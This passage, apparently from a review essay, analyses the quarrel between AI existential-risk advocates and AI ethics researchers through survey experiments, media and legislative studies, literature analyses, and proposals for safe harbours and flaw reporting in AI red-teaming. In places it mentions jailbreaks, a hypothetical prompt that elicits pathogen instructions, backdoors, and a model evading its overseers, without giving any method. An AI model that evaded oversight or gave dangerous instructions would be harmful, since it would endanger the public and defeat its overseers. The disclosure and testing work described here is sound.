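| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, though usually by too little to distinguish from chance, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

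The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. After reading about extinction, people thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, which is close to what the critics predicted. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but that alone doesn't justify ignoring it. A better reason to doubt it is that the larger Study 3 found a small rise. Study 3's reported figures imply a plausible range from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a drop as large as Study 2's but not a smaller one. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat. Each person rated every kind of outcome, whereas participants in Study 2 rated only one, and someone who has just rated extinction may judge bias differently. Study 3 also had no British participants.

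Even a perfect replication of Hoes and Gilardi's study would leave much of the distraction argument untested. Participants gave their opinions just after reading five headlines, so the study can't show the effect of reading such headlines for months. They also rated each kind of harm on its own scale, so they could rate everything as serious without giving anything up. Editors, legislators and foundations have to choose which harms to prioritize, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study them. They do have good evidence that warnings of extinction don't make ordinary readers indifferent to discrimination.

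Internet searches are a rough check on what people do outside a survey. Swoboda and colleagues draw on a 2023 analysis of policy, searches and grants, which found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were more common after that spring's warnings than before. The analysis also estimated that when searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

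These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured drove searches for both topics, which is hard to believe because OpenAI released GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. At most, the searches show that interest in present harms did not collapse.

### News coverage

Coverage of AI became more alarmed after ChatGPT appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorts sentences about AI by the kind of situation their words evoke, and finds that the share evoking a warning rose to as much as three times its earlier level. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which. Readers can take these phrases to mean extinction, a biased algorithm or nothing in particular, so it is hard to count them as coverage of either extinction risk or present harms.

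However, extinction did not dominate news coverage. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the articles that described effects of AI and to sort the harmful effects by type. Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most often. In the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about these risks, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious people misusing AI.

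This counts against the view that existential risk crowded everything else out, but it doesn't settle the matter. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. They also report totals for the whole period, whereas the critics claim that coverage changed. Testing that claim would require counting stories about present harms week by week to see whether they became rarer when Hinton resigned or the extinction statement came out. Prominence matters too, because a few famous people on the evening news could have more influence than thousands of ordinary articles. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of academic ethicists blames "spotlight-seeking luminaries" and the reporters who invite their predictions.

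### Legislators' time

American politicians still seem to have paid attention to AI's present harms in 2023 and 2024. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

State governments give accountability campaigners less reason for encouragement. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined the reports of all 18 American state AI committees that had published one. The committees gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks. They mostly discussed the risks briefly, vaguely and in isolation, whereas researchers stress how a system's effects depend on the society that uses it.

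Leach found something similar in the Senate. She analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, many of them from technology companies. Witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead of China, and the senators took up these ideas. In her account, this drew attention away from present harms.

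They also worked against the people warning of extinction. Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified at the second hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach chose her examples to illustrate themes and did not count how often anyone mentioned extinction or discrimination, so her study can't show how much time the hearings spent on each. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present concerns, and Margaret Mitchell of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper testified at another.

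Present harms also compete with one another for attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, reports that lost jobs and income made up 53.1% of what members said about threats, and control over people at work only 19.5%. Copyright and protection for the media came up most when members talked about regulation. The study leaves out debates on other subjects, so it cannot be used to judge whether talk of extinction displaced other concerns. But a union that wants rules on software that manages workers is evidently also competing for attention with predictions of mass unemployment.

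### Money

The claim about money concerns two kinds of funding, the first of which is investment in AI companies. In 2023, investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. *Nature*'s editors suspected that doomsday talk encouraged such spending, but Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success both impressed investors and alarmed the people who issued the warnings.

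The other kind is grants to accountability work, where the 2023 analysis found no sign of a shortage. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. It also renewed its support for Gebru's institute at a higher yearly rate. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

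That covers only a few months, which is often how long foundations take to decide on a grant. The foundations involved were already committed to social justice, so they were the least likely to switch to existential risk. A better test would follow donors with no settled view, or young researchers choosing a subject, over several years. The analyst, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side, describes each piece of evidence as weak on its own.

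### What companies want

The suspicion about motives is understandable, because the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about a danger that their own companies were creating. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and thought its real purpose was to slow down or misdirect the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation. Sætra and Danaher (2023) explain in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that a company that wants to avoid regulation has to look responsible, and that solemn concern about the distant future is an easy way to do so.

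But frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that warnings of catastrophe are likely to make politicians regulate more. A company that wanted people to talk about danger would also be unlikely to stop its employees from reporting it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to risks.

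Companies can use the distraction argument too. No leader of Meta signed the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and that speculation about future AI should not crowd them out. Meta had commercial reasons to say so, just as OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to sign, but we can't tell from either company's motives whether its claims are true.

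### What the critics can still argue

None of this evidence refutes the critics, because most of it shows only that accountability work did not shrink, and they can reply that it should have grown much faster. The release of ChatGPT brought AI more public and political interest than ever before, and a good share of that interest went to a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. If Gebru's grants rose a little in a year when all of AI was booming, her share of the funding may still have fallen. Nobody has worked out what would have happened without the warnings, and a precise estimate would be hard to make.

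The critics' case is stronger still where the number of places is fixed, as it is at a summit. At Bletchley Park, three of the four discussions of risk went to the concerns of those warning of extinction, and trade unions representing tens of millions of workers protested from outside. Most voters care more about discrimination than extinction, but that makes no difference at a summit. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing the event to a climate summit, which naturally concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to national governments. The comparison is only partly convincing, since companies sell hiring and surveillance software across borders too.

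*Nature*'s worry about a race also remains reasonable. Those who warn of extinction and those who sell AI agree that it will soon be immensely powerful. At the Senate hearings, Russell put the value of AI that matches human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". A senator who worries about China could take that as a reason to hurry. People who warn about powerful AI may unintentionally be helping the companies argue against any rule that slows them down, including a rule about discrimination.

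If talk of extinction were the main obstacle to accountability work, however, that work should have gained support when the talk receded. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. That year the Trump administration was dismantling Biden's AI policies, which had also covered present harms, because it considered them barriers to innovation. Accountability work in Washington did not benefit from the shift. One case proves little, since a new government had arrived with its own priorities, but it fits what Leach found in the Senate.

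### Separating the risk from its politics

Some people on the existential-risk side tried early on to end the quarrel. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that taking extinction seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Sætra and Danaher went further, proposing a procedure. They think the two sides keep confusing the assessment of a particular risk with the politics of risk, meaning who gains when a society talks about one danger instead of another.

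They assess the risks on a grid that companies use, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They tentatively place runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. They rate discrimination by AI systems as extremely likely but lower in overall impact, and environmental harm from data centres as likely, with medium or low impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The pause letter was a call to stop temporarily. A government that accepted the extinction statement as true could still decide to tolerate the risk for now and direct its effort elsewhere.

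They compare the situation to a strategy meeting at a chemical company, where one executive worries about spills and another about whether a business that burns so much carbon has a future. A sensible board would deal with the spills while planning a change to the business, rather than ask which executive was distracting it.

The grid is useful mainly because it makes people specify what they disagree about. If a critic thinks the probability of extinction is negligible, the argument should be about the evidence for that. Another critic may accept the risk and object only to the attention it gets, as AlgorithmWatch does, and then the relevant evidence concerns news coverage, summits and grants. In 2023 many people made both complaints at once, which let their opponents answer whichever was easier.

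A grid that rates risks by likelihood and severity is less useful for setting priorities. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of extinction, so each side can choose the estimate that supports its conclusion. If the two ratings are multiplied, an outcome as bad as extinction may outweigh everything else even at a low probability, and a critic who expects this has little reason to fill in the grid. A board also has one budget and the authority to divide it, but nobody has that authority over all the governments, newspapers and foundations that deal with AI.

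Some critics reject the separation. They think choosing which risks to measure is already a political act, because it privileges some people's fears and makes some futures seem more natural than others. Gebru has linked the preoccupation with existential risk to an ideology rooted in eugenics, and Bender has written that its adherents are "not natural allies" of people who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher concede that such critics are unlikely to agree on a grid with people they deeply distrust. They see a slim chance of a truce like the one Stix and Maas proposed, perhaps over algorithm audits or a ban on military uses of AI.

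## How often published research joins the two

Two studies of published papers, one of co-authorship and one of content, found that AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate fields, though their headline figures need careful reading. The studies looked for evidence that researchers in the two fields might have been learning from each other, as the Cambridge writers hoped. The 2023 quarrel over open letters could not settle this, because it involved a small part of both communities and most researchers signed nothing.

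### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI safety and AI ethics, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these papers for 114 AI safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's safeguards with a cleverly worded prompt), and 102 AI ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". The keywords also matched many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to check each match's title and abstract, and kept only papers mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

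A paper scored 1 if all its keywords came from the safety list and 0 if all of them came from the ethics list. Papers that scored in between counted as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed, and the rest split almost evenly between pure safety and pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller then scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

Next they built a network that links any two people who have written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that connect people in the same field. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal work on safety and have all written with one another. Dee, Eve and Fay work on ethics; Dee has written with Eve, and Eve with Fay. Cal has also written with Dee. Five of the six links are within a field, so homophily is five-sixths, or 83%.

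The real network scored 83.1%. If two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the score would be about 50%, so this is a strong preference for co-authors in the same field. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the fields counts once against each group but only once in the total. In the small network, three of the safety researchers' four links are within safety (75%), and two of the ethics researchers' three links are within ethics (67%).

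### The authors in the middle

Roytburg and Miller interpret their result to mean that over four-fifths of collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But this is hard to reconcile with their classification of authors. Their network contains 4,564 people with at least two papers, of whom they class 1,233 as pure safety, 1,003 as pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) as mixed.

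Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated mixed authors when they calculated homophily, but they almost certainly either dropped them or assigned each of them to one side. For every 100 links between the fields, the 73.5% figure for safety implies about 277 links within safety, and the 68.2% figure for ethics implies about 214 within ethics. That would put 491 of 591 links within a field, or 83.1%, which matches the overall figure without counting any links to a third category of author.

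The choice can change the result substantially. Suppose a seventh author, Gus, has written with both Cal and Dee. If the analyst drops Gus, homophily stays at 83%. If Gus counts as an ethics researcher because he uses slightly more ethics keywords, it falls to 75%, or six of eight links. If he gets his own category, so that both his links cross categories, it falls to 63%. Dropping people like Gus removes the authors most likely to connect the fields, and assigning them to one field hides some of the connections they make.

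The 51% is also misleading, but in the opposite direction. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "honesty", so a paper on biased hiring software could count as mixed because it mentions validation. People who publish a lot also have more chances to use a word from the other list. Co-authors seem to cluster by field, but these keywords can't measure how strongly.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and checked how many passed through the best-connected authors. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the figures in the table behind this claim are for authors. The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the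 figure was still 86.4%. Prolific authors connect researchers throughout the network, so this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

The lengths of the chains are better evidence of a gap. Chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. They connect 23.6% of pairs within safety but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. These figures don't fit a divide between two tight-knit camps, because by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. That may be because their field draws on so many disciplines.

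### What the papers discuss

Researchers can influence each other's work without co-writing papers, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the papers' contents. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers came from AIES and FAccT, the two main ethics conferences, and the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints.

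They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first was for engagement, meaning how fully the paper deals with the other field's positions or with the tensions between the fields. The second was for integration, meaning how far it combines the concerns of both fields in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The two scores together produce four modes:

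| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online. In a radical confrontation paper, researchers from one field try to discredit the other. In a compartmentalised coexistence paper, they only set the two fields' concerns side by side. In a critical bridging paper, they set out the disagreements and still find a problem the two fields can work on together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but they see some use in the other modes. Confrontation, for instance, can show whose evidence researchers in a field take seriously.

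95.4% of the papers are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether it was deliberate. A paper on detecting corrupted training data would count as disengaged simply because it has no reason to mention ethics. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Without similar counts for other neighbouring fields, such as law and criminology, it is hard to judge whether these numbers are unusually high.

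The two fields engage with each other differently. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that fears of losing control depend on abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers are nearly twice as likely as ethics papers to try to bridge the two. This fits the public quarrel, in which ethics researchers raised most of the objections. Ethics researchers may also have more reason to attack safety work if they think it is taking their share of attention.

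Only 1.7% of the papers connect the two fields, compared with the 9.5% that Roytburg and Miller classed as mixed. The two figures are based on different collections of papers and different standards. A paper can use words from both fields much more easily than it can explain how one problem belongs to both.

### Where the fields meet

Each field has concerns that the other almost never mentions. Ethics papers discuss racial disparities, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, while safety papers discuss backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and collusion among AI agents.

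But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found many shared problems, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about training data, and misuse. The fields often study the same problem for different reasons. When a system receives data unlike its training data, for example, an ethics researcher asks whether it has become unfair to some group, and a safety researcher asks whether it still works. Both fields doubt that current tests measure what they are meant to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity to bridge the fields is a joint account of what such tests can establish.

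Papers that engage closely with the other field discuss human values more often than papers that don't. Moral reasoning is a topic in 31% of the bridging papers and 31% of the confrontational ones, but in only 10% of the disengaged ones. The pattern is similar for reward modelling, a technique that trains a system to predict which outputs people prefer. A bridging paper might use it to give a model a particular group's values, while a confrontational paper is more likely to question whether anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

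None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers is about robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working properly under attack or with unusual inputs. About 20% of disengaged papers are about robustness, and at that rate about twelve of the bridging papers would be too.

This is a serious gap, because protections against one kind of harm can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that some methods for reducing toxic speech bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a system learn both robustly and privately is harder than achieving either alone. An engineer who protects a model against jailbreaks could therefore make it less fair without noticing. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating groups fairly, which would at least prompt the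 engineer to check for unfairness.

The classification is less certain than the precise percentages make it look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is modest. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. This review probably corrected some careless mistakes, but it also made the check less independent, because the model's reasoning had influenced their scores.

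The papers they checked included a random sample of only 100 that the model had classed as disengaged. If the model misclassified even 2% of the 3,373 papers it put there, about 67 papers would be missing from the other three modes, more than all the bridging papers in the study. Disengagement would still be above 90%, so the main finding would hold, but the comparisons among the rarer modes are less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer strand of work that brings social science into AI safety and is an obvious place to look for bridging papers.

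### Why researchers stay apart

Papers don't show why their authors didn't collaborate. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and interviewed 17 of them. The questions were mainly about research with human participants (such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork), which is more established in AI ethics than in AI safety. The largest group of respondents, 32 people, did technical research. The others worked on governance, philosophical questions or the social side of technology.

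Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. They also saw less advantage than researchers on the social side did in studying people over using methods such as automated benchmarks. But the groups largely agreed about how serious four risks were, including biased decisions and human extinction. At least in this sample, researchers disagreed more about what counts as good evidence than about which risks matter.

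Lack of money and time also discourages collaboration. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study with human participants. Survey participants rated lack of time as the biggest barrier. Junior researchers also depend on their supervisors. One student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the topics the student thought important while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Researchers who can publish every few months in their own field have little reason to start a slow project with people who use unfamiliar methods.

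Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. People hostile to AI safety or AI ethics are unlikely to attend a conference devoted to both, so the participants were probably more open to the other field than most researchers are. The interviewees had also volunteered, and many already had some experience of research with people.

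The association is the clearest attempt to give the two communities a shared venue. Roytburg and Miller welcome it but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The people Bo and colleagues interviewed valued the mixture of disciplines, though some thought the balance favoured safety. One said "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are a few people's impressions of a young organisation, but they suggest that the two communities work separately within it more than they work together.

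Roytburg and Miller recommend joint tracks, reviewers from both fields, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. These rules could do more than a shared programme because they would change what researchers must do to get a paper accepted.

### Permission to test

Auditing and incident reporting are promising subjects for joint work, but few papers treat them that way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety and in only one of the 21 from AI ethics. A series of proposals from 2024 to 2026 shows what joint work could produce. They start from the problem that a company can stop people from testing its models, whether they are auditing for discrimination or checking for dangerous capabilities.

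Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, described how this happens. Companies' terms of service forbid users to elicit hateful or dangerous output. These terms deter criminals but also restrict researchers testing whether a model will produce such output. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Several companies already protected people who reported security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but these protections mostly didn't cover people who got a model to produce hate speech in order to report it.

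They asked companies to make two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. It would give up claims under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, the company would not penalise these researchers' accounts, and would offer a fair appeal if it suspended one by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

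Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. They suggested that universities or non-profits could decide who gets access. But a company can't promise immunity from prosecution, so someone who made a model generate illegal images might still face criminal charges.

The proposal had forerunners on both sides. The Algorithmic Justice League had called for a similar system for reporting algorithmic harms. The Hacking Policy Council, a group concerned with security research, wanted the customary protections for people who report security flaws to extend eventually to those who report "AI misalignment". The proposal would cover both kinds of report with one set of promises.

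### How a report would travel

Permission to test is of limited use if nobody acts on the results. For about 30 years, software security researchers have had an established practice of reporting a problem privately to the vendor, then going public once the vendor has had time to fix it. But *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that this practice deals with "vulnerabilities", weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that prefers White applicants may have no such weakness. The paper proposes the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope, and an independent panel to settle disputes about what qualifies.

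In 2025, more than 30 researchers combined these ideas in a proposal. Its lead author, Longpre, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists the proposal's three parts: a standard report form, the two safe harbours, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers did about them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) then turned much of the proposal into a working online system.

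Suppose that one researcher finds that a popular model favours White names when it screens job applicants, and that another finds a prompt that makes the same model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. Their reports would travel like this:

1. Both researchers run their tests under the company's safe harbour and save the prompts and the model's answers.
2. Each opens the form and answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If employers already use the model for hiring, the first researcher answers yes, no, no. The second, who knows of no attack so far, answers no, yes, no. Anyone who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing such material can be a crime.
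3. The form then asks about the model, its version, how the researcher reached it and how to reproduce the flaw. It shows only the questions that fit the earlier answers. Six are compulsory, and a full report can have up to 30.
4. The system suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, including developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The researcher can change the list, or download the report and send it personally.
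5. Each recipient tries to reproduce the flaw and decides how urgent it is. The researcher can publish once the agreed period is over, and under the 2025 proposal the coordination centre would track whether the developer had fixed the problem.

Recipients could also ask in advance for certain kinds of reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model and a government agency subscribing to every report about effects on cybersecurity.

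The same procedure suits both researchers because they are in much the same position. Each needs permission from a company that may not welcome the result, and each has found a flaw that probably affects other companies' models, since many developers use similar data and designs. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations about such a flaw could currently take a day or more of filling in forms. Because FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, neither researcher has to decide whether the finding belongs to safety or to ethics before reporting it.

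The two researchers then need different evidence. Cattell and colleagues note that people expect a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so one rejected applicant proves little. The first researcher needs a statistical comparison like the one Gao and colleagues made with thousands of pairs of names. For the second, a single set of accurate instructions may be enough. A 90-day silence also suits the second case much better than the first. Publishing the pathogen prompt before the company blocks it would help anyone who wants to misuse it, whereas rejected applicants benefit from learning about the bias as soon as possible, because they can then complain or sue.

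A report also doesn't give either side everything it ultimately wants. A company can thank the first researcher and do nothing, leaving the rejected applicants with no explanation or compensation. In Bovens's terms, the applicants still need a forum that can impose consequences, though the report could become evidence in one. For people worried about losing control of AI, the main limitation is that outside testers usually see only released models, so they would never learn of a model that evaded its overseers inside the laboratory.

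### What companies have adopted

An early draft of the first proposal led OpenAI to extend its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found it unclear which activities this protected. A year later, no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

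In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour that companies can adopt for good-faith testing of their AI. CyberScoop reported that it was meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as ordinary security. It protects a researcher only when the company being tested has adopted it.

Companies' reporting channels still tend to separate the two kinds of flaw. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve channels, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Anthropic's and Google's channels accept reports of vulnerabilities in the companies' own systems, and Google sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities and another for safety incidents. Only three of the twelve channels let people report anonymously. The researchers found little sign that developers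 publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI is meant to avoid this problem. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were working to connect more. It does not send reports directly to regulators. Its effect on how many flaws people report, or how quickly companies fix them, is still a question for future research.

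Companies will probably accept the security half of this system more readily than the discrimination half. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can block it before attackers find it, and may be grateful for the warning. But a well-documented report of racial bias might end up in a lawsuit like the one against Workday, so the developer has a reason to keep it out of a public database.

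## Three campaign groups and their funders

Campaign groups have to decide what to ask legislators and the public to care about, whereas a researcher can report a flaw in a model without deciding whether it belongs to existential-risk or accountability work. Encode, a youth-led American group, began by campaigning about software that scores criminal defendants and later took up catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute began with existential risk and now also campaigns about children, jobs and concentrated power. AlgorithmWatch has kept to accountability work and has published its reasons.

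### Encode's second agenda

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, as a high-school student in 2020. She opposed Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. These scores usually come from a formula that assigns points for a few facts about the defendant, such as age, earlier arrests and missed court dates. The judge receives the total as an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. Critics object that arrest records partly reflect where police patrol, so two people who behaved alike can get different scores. Voters rejected the measure that November, which left in place a cash bail system that is also hard on poor defendants.

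Encode's scope had widened by October 2023, when it and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for licensing of advanced AI, citing both present harms and emerging threats. In 2024, Encode co-sponsored the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. The timing of the shift suggests a response to ChatGPT and the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Young people also have a reason to care about both kinds of harm, since they use today's systems and expect to live with much more powerful ones.

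Encode still organises young people for or against particular laws, but it seems to focus less on its original subject. Gold (2026), in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*, lists the top goals of a group that appears to be Encode: preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own AI laws, protecting people against digital fakes, and promoting design that helps and protects users. The last two address present harm, so accountability is still among the group's goals. But this work would mostly protect teenagers who use chatbots and victims of deepfakes, and the list does not mention defendants who are given risk scores.

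The change got Encode into meetings it might not otherwise have attended, including the one that produced the Future of Life Institute's declaration. The drawbacks are harder to measure. Defendants may have lost an advocate that was good at interesting young people in algorithms in criminal justice, though larger organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) still work on the subject.

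### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration came about

The Future of Life Institute has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from "extreme large-scale risks", according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its 2023 pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but its main demand was a halt to training the most powerful models. By 2026 the institute was giving those two concerns much more prominence.

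The reason was partly strategic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Anger at AI companies was also growing on both the left and the right. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told the paper that no other issue had the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck fighting for the same thing as Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders. The institute's newer concerns may be sincere as well as useful to it, but it clearly knew that its original message was hard to sell.

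The Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. Guests learned who else was coming only when they walked in, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an article reposted by the Institute for Family Studies. The Future of Life Institute's page for the event lists people from both sides of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with superhuman AI, and the ACLU's head of analytics, who oversees its technical work on algorithmic justice. The page also lists staff of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the AFL-CIO union federation, the conservative Heritage Foundation and Encode. The entry for Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, describes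 the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety as "counterproductive for both sides".

The NBC News article *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* reports that a coalition ranging from the Progressive Democrats of America to the Congress of Christian Leaders, and including the American Federation of Teachers, had drafted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) at several earlier gatherings, and that the New Orleans meeting was held to ratify it. The Future of Life Institute convened the participants, ran the process and published the declaration on 4 March.

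The Future of Life Institute wrote the preamble on its own. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people as workers, carers, companions and decision-makers, and says that an influential fringe wants to alter or replace humanity itself. In the institute's January version, the institute's name appears under the preamble, and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles that follow. The text separates the reasons from the demands, much as Stix and Maas recommended when they proposed an incompletely theorised agreement.

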